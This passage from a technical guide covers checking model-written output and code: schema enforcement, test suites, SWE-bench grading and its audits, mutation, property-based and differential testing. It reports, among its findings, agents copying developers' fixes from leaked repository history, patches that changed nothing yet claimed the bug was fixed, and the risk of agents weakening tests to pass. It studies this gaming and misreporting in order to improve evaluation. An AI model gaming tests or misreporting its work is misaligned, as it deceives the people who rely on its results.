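In ExtractBench, validity fell largely because the providers' constrained modes support only some schemas. All three providers rejected the résumé schema, although the models had produced valid output in 26 of 42 attempts when the schema was only included in the prompt. No model produced valid output for a financial schema with 369 fields, with or without enforcement. Enforcement did help in some cases, such as raising GPT-5.2's score on research papers from 6.2% to 51.0%. A rejected schema causes a visible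 failure, but a pipeline that then falls back to unconstrained output should record that it did.

Enforcement also changes what the schema check can detect. When Ray only asked for JSON, 12.0% of the answers to the reasoning problems were valid and correct, 49.5% were valid but wrong, and 38.5% were invalid. With enforcement, 11.0% were valid and correct and 88.9% were valid but wrong. The share of valid, correct answers barely changed, but almost all the failures that the check had caught became errors that it missed. If malformed outputs count as wrong, the check's false acceptance rate rose from 56% to nearly 100%. Passing a schema that the decoder already enforces is therefore no evidence that the values are right.

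### Choosing the schema

Requiring a field exposes omissions, as in the storage example, but when the schema is enforced, it also forces the model to write something even if the source contains no such value. According to OpenAI's guide, the model can then invent values if the input is unrelated to the schema. OpenAI's constrained mode requires every field, and OpenAI recommends allowing `null`, an explicit empty value, for optional ones.

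An explicit `null` is more informative than a missing field. In a recipe example from Google's *Structured outputs* guide, preparation time is optional and the sample reply omits it. A program can't determine from that reply whether the recipe gave no preparation time or the model failed to extract it. A `null` can also be wrong, but a later check can find every `null` and compare it with the source.

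Requirements on lists need the same care. One of Chavan's tasks called for a web search and then an email. The smallest model produced only the search, with or without the constraint, and the output was valid because the schema required at least one call. Requiring two calls would have exposed the missing email, but it would not have caught a call with meaningless content. Another model produced both calls and received full marks, although its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

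The schema should also give the model a valid way to report a problem. Li's schema has a status field that can be "accepted", "needs clarification" or "rejected" for safety reasons. In the temperature example, an "other" option with a text field could have preserved the "K". The next program has to handle these answers, and models don't always give them when they should. In Luv Verma's test, Mistral-7B called a function 54% of the time when none of the available functions suited the request.

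An enumeration, a fixed list of allowed values, prevents invented names. With a list of the menu's real additions, the model could not have written "pineapple". But a constrained model may instead pick a wrong value from the list, so enumerations work best when the list is complete or includes "other".

Some rules involve several fields, such as an end time that must be later than the start time. JSON Schema can't compare two values in the same file, so ordinary code has to check these rules after generation. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Amit Verma (2026) tested nine models on four such rules and found no violations, but he applied the rules only to outputs that had already passed the single-field checks.

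Overly strict schema constraints cause false rejections. Amit Verma's schema required identifiers to begin with a letter, so it rejected `888_7th_avenue`, a faithful version of a street address. Of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 28 failures, 18 were texts that exceeded a length limit, and all 18 passed when Verma rechecked them with higher limits. A constraint that the next program doesn't need only adds repair attempts.

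The validator's message can also omit errors the model needs to fix. In the same study, 681 of 1,126 failures were JSON wrapped in Markdown code fences. Only 48% of these passed once Verma removed the fences. The others broke another rule, usually a length limit, which wasn't in the parse error message. Stripping the fences first and sending back any remaining errors makes sense, though Verma hasn't tested whether this saves attempts.

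Field names also affect the values, because the model reads each name before writing its value. Le replaced the field name `steps` with "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps", without changing the structure. On school maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 81.3% to 89.1%, while Llama-3.2-3B's fell from 60.5% to 48.5%. Renaming a field therefore changes the prompt, and the team should measure accuracy again afterwards. Field order matters for a similar reason. OpenAI's constrained mode writes fields in the order the schema lists them, so a reasoning field helps only if it comes before the answer.

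### What a pass guarantees, and why these checks come first

If an output passes a schema check, the text parses and every value satisfies the rules for its place in the file. If code passes a type check, its operations receive the types of value they expect, within the limits of the language's type system and except where the code opts out. If code compiles, it satisfies the rules its compiler enforces. None of these checks compares the output with the request, so a correct output and a well-formed answer to a different question can both pass.

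Format, type and compilation checks still belong at the start of the pipeline because they take very little time and compute compared with a deployment or a simulation, either of which would be wasted on a file that doesn't parse. The same file, rules and tool version produce the same result every time, so failures are easy to reproduce. The checks also report the position of the fault, which is useful in a repair prompt.

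Constrained decoding also adds little delay, though the delay varies more. Luv Verma found that a JSON constraint made generation 1.05 to 1.27 times slower. In Chavan's tests of two tools, XGrammar prepared a schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds, while Outlines took 2 to 5 seconds on average and 19.5 seconds at worst. Preparation time matters when a pipeline builds a new schema for each request, but hardly at all when it reuses one thousands of times.

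## Running existing tests, and how wrong code passes

The faulty `mean_flow` function passed a parser, a type checker, a compiler and a linter, but running it once on readings of 10, 20 and 30 would have exposed the fault, because it returns 30 instead of 20. A *test* automates this kind of run by calling the program with a chosen input and comparing the result with an expected value. The expected value is the oracle, and the test is reliable only if the person or program that supplied that value got it right.

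Many established projects have large collections of tests, called test suites, so running them is an obvious way to check a model's change to the code. If the tests pass, the program gave the expected results in the cases people thought to test.

### How tests accept a change

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, tests models on problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the grading, which works roughly like this:

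1. The benchmark starts from a problem that the developers have since fixed, with the code as it stood before the fix.
2. The model reads the problem report and the old code, and writes a *patch*, which is a set of edits. It doesn't see the tests.
3. The grader applies the patch and adds the tests that came with the developers' own fix.
4. It runs *fail-to-pass* tests, which fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed.
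5. It also runs *pass-to-pass* tests, or regression tests, which pass on the old code and should still pass.
6. The patch counts as correct only if all of these tests pass.

Fail-to-pass tests give evidence that the patch fixed the reported problem, and regression tests give evidence that it didn't break anything else. A fail-to-pass test could check that `mean_flow` returns 20 for readings of 10, 20 and 30. A regression test could check that it returns 0 for two readings of 0, which the old code happens to get right.

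A live pipeline often has no fail-to-pass test, because developers usually write that test together with the fix, which doesn't exist yet. If the requester doesn't supply one, only the regression tests are left, and a patch that changes nothing will pass all of them.

### Four ways for a wrong change to pass

Suppose `mean_flow` has only the two tests above. The first three changes in this table pass both. In the last row, the fail-to-pass test itself is wrong.

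| Problem | What the change does | Why it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Thin coverage | Divides by 3 instead of by the number of readings | The only test with non-zero readings has three of them |
| Partial fix | Corrects `mean_flow` but leaves the same mistake in `mean_pressure` | No test calls `mean_pressure` |
| Damage elsewhere | Divides by the number of readings, so an empty list now causes a crash | No test uses an empty list |
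| Bug in the test | Leaves the wrong division in place | Someone copied the expected value, 30, from the old program's output |

The crash is easy to miss because the obvious fix causes it. The old code divided by one less than the number of readings, so for an empty list it divided 0 by −1 and returned 0. If another part of the program relied on that 0, the fix breaks that part.

All four happen in real projects. In SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same type, one task from the forum software NodeBB is to let people register with an invitation but no email address. Both tests still supply an email address, so neither covers the new feature.

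Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, describe a partial fix to the machine-learning library scikit-learn. A setting that should have accepted fractions between 0 and 1 raised an error. A model corrected some of the code involved, but certain fractions still raised an error.

They also describe a wrong patch to SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. SymPy rejects points with imaginary coordinates, but when automatic evaluation was switched off, it also rejected points with ordinary coordinates. The model's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. This removed the reported error and passed the tests, but it also allowed points with imaginary coordinates when evaluation was off. The developers' own fix kept the check and corrected how it recognises imaginary numbers.

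The clearest example of a bug in a test comes from flipt, a program for switching software features on and off. Its "is not one of" operator originally did the same thing as "is one of". The developers later corrected it, but SWE-Bench Pro's tests come from the earlier version. One test checks whether 3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4. The correct result is true, but the test requires false, so it fails a correct program and passes one that reproduces the old bug.

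This matters for regression tests in general, because they protect whatever the program did when someone wrote them, including its mistakes.

### Comparing patches with the developers' fix

In a March 2025 study, Wang and colleagues measured how often wrong patches pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected from SWE-bench with the help of software engineers. They used the 877 passing patches from three coding tools, so the rates describe older tools.

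The benchmark had run only the test files that the developers edited for each fix. When the researchers ran all of each project's test files, 68 of the 877 patches (7.8%) failed a test that the developers' fix passed. One of these patches, in the web framework Django, encoded data in a form that the existing decoding function couldn't read. Running the whole suite takes longer but requires no new tests, so a pipeline that has the time should run it before accepting a patch.

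The researchers then looked for errors that the full suites missed. They built a tool called PatchDiff, which searches for inputs on which the model's patch and the developers' fix behave differently:

1. It runs the existing tests and records which functions they call on the way to the edited code.
2. It selects up to ten functions that the tests call directly, preferring those closest to the edits.
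3. It shows a language model both patches and the surrounding code, and asks for tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other.
4. If a generated test fails with both patches, it asks the model to repair the test.
5. It runs each remaining test 20 times with each patch. It keeps a test only if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. Two correct programs can behave differently where the request leaves the behaviour open, so the researchers inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand to check whether they were wrong. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51, mostly because the problem report didn't make clear which behaviour was right.

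To estimate the overall error rate, they assumed that the same share of all 260 patches was wrong, which gives about 74. They added 23 that had failed the full test suites but that PatchDiff hadn't flagged, for a total of about 97 wrong patches out of 877, or 11%. This counts every undecided patch as correct. If all of them were wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%. Some patches for which PatchDiff found no difference could also be wrong.

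| Fault in the 22 wrong patches | Patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the reported problem but broke something else | 11 |
| Fixed the problem for only some valid inputs | 6 |
| Added an unrelated change that altered behaviour | 3 |
| Contained a plain coding error in a part that no test ran | 2 |

Half of the 22 had also passed every test in their projects.

In 21 of the 77 inspected patches, the difference came from something the model had added, and in 4 it came from something the model had left out. Omissions may be rare here because the fail-to-pass tests would catch most patches that leave out the main change. In configuration files, by contrast, omissions seem to be common. Faulty additions accounted for 8 of the 22 wrong patches, so edits that the request doesn't seem to need deserve a close look.

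PatchDiff needs a finished fix to compare against, so it can't check new work directly. The same idea works when a model rewrites an existing program, because the old program can serve as the reference.

### When the suite has no test for the change

SWE-bench includes only problems for which the developers wrote a fail-to-pass test. Chong and colleagues worked with ordinary project histories, where many changes come without new tests. They took 212 changes to eight open-source C projects, most of them bug fixes of a few lines. They gave models the original description and the affected file, ran the project's tests on the result, and then inspected every patch by hand.

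GPT-4o, now an old model, was the strongest of the three tested. Its patches passed 124 of the 143 test suites the researchers could run (87%), but only 69 of its 212 patches (33%) were correct on manual inspection.

These percentages cover different sets of patches, but the counts still set a minimum on how many wrong patches passed. One of the eight projects has no test suite. In the other seven, GPT-4o got 60 patches right. Even if all 60 were among the 124 that passed, at least 64 of those that passed were wrong, more than half.

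The video-processing project FFmpeg is the extreme case. GPT-4o's patches passed all 56 test-suite runs, but only 10 of its 75 patches for the project were right, so at least 46 of the passes were false acceptances. The suites mostly showed that FFmpeg still did what it had done before.

Of GPT-4o's 143 wrong patches, 76 were incorrect attempts at a fix and 14 were partial fixes. In one partial fix, a function had to release memory in two places, but the model added the release in only one. Another 15 patches changed nothing, although at least one came with a statement that the bug was fixed. A pipeline can reject an empty patch without running any tests.

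The existing tests did catch some damage. When GPT-4o deleted three unrelated cases from a parser generator called packcc, the test suite failed.

The models had only one attempt and saw only one file, and two of the three were small enough to run on a laptop. Current agents can search a whole project and run its tests themselves, so they should get more of these changes right. The test suites would still be no better at detecting the changes the agents get wrong.

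A pipeline can partly fill the gap by requiring the agent to write a test for its change, then running that test on the old code as well. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) use this rule for grading, requiring the agent's tests to fail on the code before the patch. A test that passes on both versions gives no evidence that the patch fixed anything. But a test based on the same misreading as the patch will also fail before the change and pass after it.

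### What maintainers accept

Maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, look for more than correct behaviour. In a review published in March 2026, researchers asked four active maintainers to judge 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The tasks came from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, the projects the maintainers worked on. Of the patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

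The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had previously accepted. They accepted only 68% of them. Some of the rejections of AI patches must therefore reflect differences of opinion between maintainers, or standards that have since changed. To allow for this, the researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

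After this adjustment for human patches, the acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, compared with about 35 points before it. Even with the adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have entered the project.

It would be a mistake to read this as half of the patches being functionally wrong. The maintainers gave different main reasons for rejecting a patch:

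- it didn't solve the reported problem
- it broke other code
- its quality was too low, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions

Only the first two are faults in what the program does. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the acceptance rate hardly changed, but many patches moved from failing the tests to failing only on quality. Quality problems may not matter in a throwaway script, but they can be a good reason to reject a patch in a project that people have to maintain for years.

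The newest model in the review was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may be different now. Each model had a single attempt with no feedback, whereas human contributors normally revise a patch after comments. The maintainers had to judge the patches without running the tests or a linter.

### When the tests reject correct code

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because the benchmark's tests rejected too many correct patches. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or description of about 82 tasks, which is 59.4% of those reviewed and 16% of the whole benchmark.

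The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that required a particular way of solving the problem. One task was to make a diagram tool in pylint use Python's type information. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which isn't in the description, so a working solution with a different function name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour missing from the description. The description of a SymPy task covered one of three problems that the developers had fixed together, but the tests covered all three.

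The maintainers found much less of this. They reviewed the 31 patches that had failed the tests, which covered 27 tasks, and found a valid patch for only one task. At least part of the difference comes from the samples, since OpenAI had selected tasks that a strong model kept failing.

OpenAI also found that all the leading models it tested had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems or solutions. A model that has memorized the developers' fix can use a name that the tests require but the description omits. An equally good solution from a model that hasn't memorized the fix would fail the tests.

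OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated these under a researcher's supervision and confirmed faults in 200 (27.4% of the 731). In a separate review, software engineers found faults in 249 (34.1%).

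| Type of fault | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| The tests are too strict and enforce details the task doesn't mention | Correct patches fail |
| The description omits requirements that the tests check | Reasonable patches fail |
| The tests cover too little of the requested feature | Incomplete patches pass |
| The description is misleading or contradicts the tests | Patches that follow the description fail |

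The agents judged thin tests to be the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks, and the engineers judged them to be the main fault in 9.4%. Both figures are probably too low, because the filter that selected tasks for review relied partly on records of failed attempts, and wrong code that passes a thin test isn't recorded as a failure.

Datacurve, a startup with a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, measured errors in individual verdicts instead. According to VentureBeat, it ran ten model configurations three times on 30 random tasks from each benchmark, and a language model judged whether each patch did what the task asked. SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted a wrong patch in 8.5% of cases and rejected a correct one in 24%. For DeepSWE, the figures were 0.3% and 1.1%. Datacurve's website gives the SWE-Bench Pro figures as 8% and 25%.

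These percentages must be shares of all the runs that Datacurve reviewed, rather than false acceptance and false rejection rates, because VentureBeat also reports that about a third of all verdicts were wrong, which is the sum of 8.5% and 24%. Noqta's *AI Coding Benchmarks Are Broken. Here's What to Measure* (2026) gives the number of reviewed runs for SWE-Bench Pro as 789, so the tests accepted about 67 wrong patches and rejected about 189 correct ones. The false acceptance rate must be higher than 8.5%, because it divides the same 67 by the number of wrong patches alone.

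Datacurve has a commercial interest in the comparison, although it has published its tasks and the records of its runs. It also used a judge model, and such models often miss omissions, so the judge may have approved some incomplete patches and made the 8.5% too low.

The same audit found that SWE-Bench Pro gave agents a copy of the project that still contained its later history, including the developers' fix. In more than 12% of the reviewed runs, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 looked up the fix and copied it. The copied code may well be correct, but the result is weak evidence of how the model will do on a problem that nobody has solved. A project copy used to test models on past changes should therefore contain no history after the starting point.

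SWE-Bench Pro's instructions also told agents not to modify the tests. The rule is sensible, since an agent could otherwise pass by weakening them, but it seems to have also discouraged agents from writing new tests. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 wrote and ran their own tests in more than 80% of runs on DeepSWE, but in only 28% and 18%, respectively, on SWE-Bench Pro. A pipeline can lock the existing test files and still ask the agent to add new ones.

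### Testing whether a maintainer would merge the change

FrontierCode, which Cognition introduced in June 2026, is meant to measure whether a maintainer would accept a patch. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it too has an interest in how people measure such agents. Lu and colleagues had maintainers write tasks for their own projects and divide the grading criteria into *blockers*, which would stop them from accepting a patch, and less important quality criteria. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero.

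Ordinary tests check behaviour, and the project's build and lint commands check that the patch fits the project. Other rules limit the patch's size and which files it may change. For tasks with many valid solutions, a language model adapts the tests to the names and structure the agent chose, which avoids failures like the one involving `get_annotation`. A language model also reviews qualities such as readability.

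Before a task is accepted, its author writes a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution and tries to get it past the grading criteria. The author then writes a correct solution that differs from the reference and checks whether it fails. Any team could test its own suite the same way, and a handful of such solutions would quickly show whether the suite is too loose or too strict.

Some blockers don't concern the code's present behaviour. In one task, the agent had to send all warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and wrote the remaining lines directly to the error stream. The program printed the right text, but the patch failed because the lines would go to different places if someone later changed the function. A low FrontierCode score therefore doesn't show how often the code malfunctions.

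Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released in October 2026, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on requirements that an agent should be able to infer, such as fixing a bug in neighbouring code when the bug report mentions only one place, as with the mistake left in `mean_pressure`.

| Model | Score on version 2.0 (%) | Score on version 1.1 (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
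| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5 | 54.6 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8 | 53.3 | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6 | 47.6 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3 | 47.5 | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7 | 44.2 | 26.5 |

These are weighted scores, not percentages of patches that were acceptable, because a patch that clears every blocker can still lose points on quality. The stricter version also separates the models more. Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 were about 10 points apart on the older version and 28 apart on the stricter one.

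The maintainers' own code needed corrections too. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project accepted, and the reviews often found subtle cases that the original handled badly. In one project, an agent checking the tasks found a security hole in the accepted code, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers.

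## Finding and filling the gaps in a test suite

A test suite can miss an error because no test uses an input that triggers it, or because a test that does has the wrong expected value. Several techniques for finding these gaps differ mainly in where the correct expected value comes from. The easiest way to compare them is to try each on the same fault.

Suppose a factory measures how far each part's diameter deviates from its nominal size, in whole micrometres. The request is to accept a part if the deviation is at most 5 in either direction. The model returns this:

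```python
def in_tolerance(deviation):
    if deviation < -5:
        return False
    if deviation >= 5:
        return False
    return True
```

The second condition should be `> 5`. As written, the function rejects a good part that is exactly 5 micrometres too wide but handles every other part correctly. The suite's three tests, which expect the function to reject −8, accept 0 and reject 8, all pass.

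### Coverage and boundary values

*Statement coverage* is the share of a program's statements that the tests run. *Branch coverage* is the share of its conditions' outcomes, true and false, that the tests produce. The three tests reach 100% on both measures, because −8 makes the first condition true, 8 makes the second true, and 0 makes both false. The tests run the faulty line, but never with the one input that would expose the fault.

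Coverage also doesn't measure whether the results are right. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) points out that a suite can reach 100% line coverage without any meaningful *assertions* (statements that compare a result with its expected value). *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) found that model-written and human-written tests had nearly equal coverage on real Python bugs but differed greatly in how well they detected them.

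Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, had 11 models write tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs. When given the corrected code, models whose tests had higher average branch coverage also detected more of the bugs (a correlation of 0.86). But the correlation was weak among suites from the same model, and it was weak in every comparison when the models were given the buggy code. High coverage is therefore poor evidence that a particular suite would catch a fault, though low coverage is more useful because it identifies code that no test runs.

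*Boundary-value testing* uses inputs just below, at and just above each limit. For this function, those are −6, −5, −4, 4, 5 and 6. The request determines the expected result for each one. The function should accept the part at 5 but doesn't, so that test fails.

### Mutation testing

*Mutation testing* measures how well a test suite detects small mistakes. A tool makes many copies of the program, called *mutants*, each with one small change, and runs the suite on every copy. A test that fails on a mutant "kills" it. If every test passes, the suite does not detect that change.

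| Mutant | Inputs where it behaves differently | Killed by −8, 0 and 8? |
|---|---|---|
| First `return False` becomes `return True` | Below −5 | Yes, by −8 |
| Second `return False` becomes `return True` | 5 and above | Yes, by 8 |
| `return True` becomes `return False` | −5 to 4 | Yes, by 0 |
| `< -5` becomes `<= -5` | Only −5 | No |
| `>= 5` becomes `> 5` | Only 5 | No |

The *mutation score* is the share of mutants that the suite kills, here 3/5, or 60%. Adding a test at −5 kills the fourth mutant and raises the score to 80%. The last mutant is the correct program, and killing it requires a test at 5. If the tester takes the expected result from the request, that test fails on the original function and exposes the fault. If the tester copies the result from the function's own output, the test passes and the score reaches 100%, but the suite will now fail a corrected function.

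Mutation testing normally starts from a suite that passes on the current code, which excludes any test that exposes an existing fault. Zhao and colleagues therefore didn't apply it to tests written for buggy code. Mutation testing is better suited to checking whether a suite would catch future mistakes.

Some mutants behave exactly like the original program. Changing `>= 5` to `> 4` makes no difference for whole numbers, so no test can kill that mutant, and it shouldn't count towards the score. According to *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026), the effort of reviewing such survivors by hand often outweighs the ease of generating mutants by fixed rules. The study also found that a language model produces subtler mutants if it can see the existing tests, which lets it target what they miss.

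Meta uses LLMs both to find gaps in a test suite and to fill them. In *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025), engineers describe a concern in ordinary language, and the system generates relevant mutants and tests that kill them. It originally discarded any test that failed on the code change under review, because nobody can merge a failing test. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) points out that some of these discarded tests pass on the previous version. Such a test shows that the change altered the program's behaviour, although an engineer still has to decide whether that was intended.

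### Properties, relations and references

Boundary tests need an expected value for every input. *Property-based testing* replaces these values with a rule that must hold for all valid inputs. A *generator* draws many inputs, and the test checks the rule on each. In Hypothesis, a Python library for such tests, one rule for the factory function looks like this:

```python
@given(st.integers(-20, 20))
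def test_accepts_good_parts(d):
    if abs(d) <= 5:
        assert in_tolerance(d)
```

This test fails at 5. When a failing input is large, such as a list of 60 readings, the library also *shrinks* it to a smaller input that still fails, which makes the fault easier to find.

The generator's range affects how likely it is to test a particular value. If it draws 100 whole numbers uniformly at random from −20 to 20, it has about a 92% chance of including 5. If it draws them from −1,000 to 1,000, the chance is about 5%.

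A test can also miss a fault because it checks the wrong property. The faulty function satisfies the rule "every accepted part deviates by at most 5" because its error is to accept too few parts. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, give a similar example of a test that checks only whether a sorting function's output is in order, and so passes a function that drops some of the elements.

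Models can now write useful tests of this kind for large, mature programs. Naziri and colleagues ran a coding agent on ten of them, including the PostgreSQL database and the GCC compiler, and filed 180 bug reports. Other people had independently reported 44 of the bugs. Of the remaining 136, maintainers had confirmed 65 and rejected 3 when the study appeared, and most of the rest were awaiting a response. Most of the bugs caused wrong results rather than crashes, so they would have been silent errors. In 78% of the tests, the property being checked came from the program's documentation, which suggests that good documentation makes the method much easier to apply.

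The agent also raises many false alarms. It came from an earlier project, *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), where it reported 984 likely bugs in Python packages. Its developers reviewed 50 of the higher-ranked reports and judged 28 to be real. In *PBT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 100 property-based testing problems, the best agent found 83% of the bugs. The eight models in the main comparison, each run with two prompts, together found 99.5%, so a second model may find bugs that the first one misses.

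*Metamorphic testing* is useful when nobody knows the right answer for a single input but people know how the answers for two inputs should be related. The tester runs the program on one input, changes the input in a known way, runs it again and compares the results. For the factory function, reversing the sign of the deviation should not change the verdict. The function accepts −5 and rejects 5, so at least one verdict is wrong, though the test doesn't show which. The test would also have missed the fault if the model had made the same mistake at both limits.

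One relation can check any number of generated inputs. According to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), the method dates from 1998 and has been used by organisations including Meta, NASA and Google. True relations are hard to find. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) notes that people usually guess them or extract them from existing material, so a violation may only mean that the relation was wrong. Mathematical optimisation is an exception because its theory supplies proven relations.

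*Differential testing* runs two implementations on the same inputs and compares their outputs, as PatchDiff did with model-written and human patches. The reference implementation could be the program's previous version, another library, or a slow but simple version of the same calculation. In this example, it could be `abs(deviation) <= 5`. Comparing it with the model's function on every whole number from −20 to 20 gives 40 agreements and one disagreement, at 5. The comparison can't detect a mistake that both implementations share.

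| Technique | Where the right answer comes from | When it is worth the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | It doesn't use one | Almost always, to find code that no test runs |
| Boundary values | The request, for each input | Wherever the request or the code contains a limit |
| Mutation testing | The expected values already in the suite | When the code is important and the suite will check many later changes |
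| Property-based testing | A rule for all valid inputs | When inputs vary widely and the documentation states clear rules |
| Metamorphic testing | A known relation between two results | When single results are too hard to work out, as in many simulations |
| Differential testing | Another implementation | When a model is rewriting or speeding up a program that already works |

### What model-written tests leave out

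In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) looked for the situations that model-written tests tend to miss. They had four models write tests for 895 complex Java functions, prompting each model in four ways, which produced 14,320 tests.

Of the tests, 19.7% failed to compile or run successfully, and another 8.2% were mostly placeholders from one of the test-writing tools. The remaining 72.1% were scored. More than half of the excluded tests came from Qwen3-Coder-30B. GPT-5.4 had the lowest exclusion rate, at 13.4%.

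The researchers scored the remaining tests against *obligations*, which are behaviours that the function's code suggests someone should test. There are three groups:

- **Inputs.** The type of each parameter determines some obligations. An object should be tested with null (no object at all), text and lists with an empty value, and a number with zero and a negative value. If the code compares a number with a constant, the tests should include values below, at and above it. A program reads the tests to see which of these values they pass to which parameter.
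- **Control flow.** The researchers force a condition to be always true and then always false, or remove the contents of a block. If no assertion fails after a change, the tests have not checked that behaviour.
- **Results.** The researchers alter what the function returns or which error it raises. Again, an assertion has to fail. A crash doesn't count, because it could happen even if the test never checked the result.

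The tests covered null inputs in 34.8% of applicable cases, empty inputs in 38.8% and negative inputs in 23.8%. They covered both true and false inputs more than 93% of the time. Removing the contents of *catch blocks*, which run after an error, made an assertion fail for only about one block in ten, a score of 0.100. The tests checked ordinary return values much better, with a score of 0.842.

A test suite can reach full branch coverage without testing null inputs. If a condition is true when a string is null or empty, one empty and one non-empty input cover both outcomes. A mutation score can also hide missing error tests. PIT, the standard mutation tool in the study, created mutants for only 45% of the catch blocks, so missing tests for the rest may not lower the score.

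When GPT-5.4 wrote a plan of inputs and cases before writing its tests, its coverage of null rose from 33% to 66%, and its coverage of values exactly at a limit, like the 5 in the factory function, rose from 50% to 95%. Even with a plan, it scored only 11% on catch blocks.

Some of these gaps may be harmless, since a function may never receive null in practice. The program also could not determine the value of 29.3% of the arguments in the tests, so the true coverage of inputs may be higher. A more basic limit is that the method derives its obligations from the code, so it won't produce an obligation to test a requirement that the code omits.

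### Tests that copy the code's mistake

A model that sees the code often treats it as a description of what the program should do, as Konstantinou and colleagues' results suggested. Zhao and colleagues give an example from a Java library, where a function for comparing two pieces of text had a bug that made it return false when the texts contained the same characters but were stored as different types. A model shown the corrected code wrote a test asserting that "abc" equals "abc" across the two types, but when the same model was shown the buggy code, it wrote a test asserting that they are unequal.

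Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens. They took 145 real code changes from three Python projects (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas), inserted small faults that the projects' own tests didn't catch, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 write tests for the faulty code. They ran each test on both the faulty and the correct version. The table below gives the lowest and highest shares among the three projects and illustrates the same categories with the factory function.

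| On faulty code | On correct code | What the test does | Example | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | Reveals the fault | Expects 5 to be accepted | 2.4–4.8% |
| Passes | Fails | Enforces the fault | Expects 5 to be rejected | 8.4–16.9% |
| Passes | Passes | Can't distinguish the versions | Expects 0 to be accepted | 41.4–69.5% |
| Fails | Fails | Is invalid | Expects 0 to be rejected | 15.9–37.0% |

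Test generators usually keep only the tests that pass on the code they are given. In this experiment, that rule would have discarded every test that revealed a fault and kept every test that enforced one. Between 83% and 91% of the enforcing tests still enforced their fault at the end of the project history studied. When somebody fixes such a fault, the test fails on the correct code, and a repair loop could then put the fault back.

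In model-written tests, the expected values seem to be a bigger problem than the inputs. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, collected 6,066 hard-to-find faults in model-written Python programs. In their terms, a test *triggers* a fault if its input produces a wrong result, and *detects* the fault if its expected value also shows that the result is wrong. Generated suites selected for high statement coverage, branch coverage or mutation score triggered 32% to 39% of the faults but detected only 1% to 2%.

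The researchers then hid the code and had the model work out the expected results from the task description. Detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average, a large relative gain, but most of the faults still went undetected.

### Tests that invent requirements

Tests written from the description alone can also reject correct programs. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, models wrote test suites for 164 programming problems without seeing any solution. The researchers ran the suites on 1,560 correct and 904 wrong solutions. The Qwen2.5 models' suites caught 94% to 99.8% of the wrong solutions but accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct ones.

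The high catch rate is weak evidence that the suites are good, since a suite that rejects every program catches all the wrong ones. In a separate check of 164 suites written by one model, 70% ran properly but rejected the reference solution because an assertion was wrong. One invalid test is enough to make a suite reject a correct program. If each test independently has a 90% chance of being valid, a suite of ten has only a 35% chance of having no invalid tests.

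Models newer than the Qwen2.5 family had the same problem when they answered without first reasoning. GPT-5.1's test suites accepted 36% of correct solutions, and Claude Opus 4.8's accepted 44%. On a sample of 80 problems, reasoning raised the figure for Opus from 49% to 79% but didn't help GPT-5.1.

In *Consistency Meets Verification*, Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026) examined 100 invalid tests to find out what had gone wrong. The examples here are invented to show how each error could look for the factory function.

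| Cause | Tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expects behaviour that nobody requested | 28 | Requires a particular error message for text input |
| Calls a function wrongly | 19 | Passes the nominal size as a second argument |
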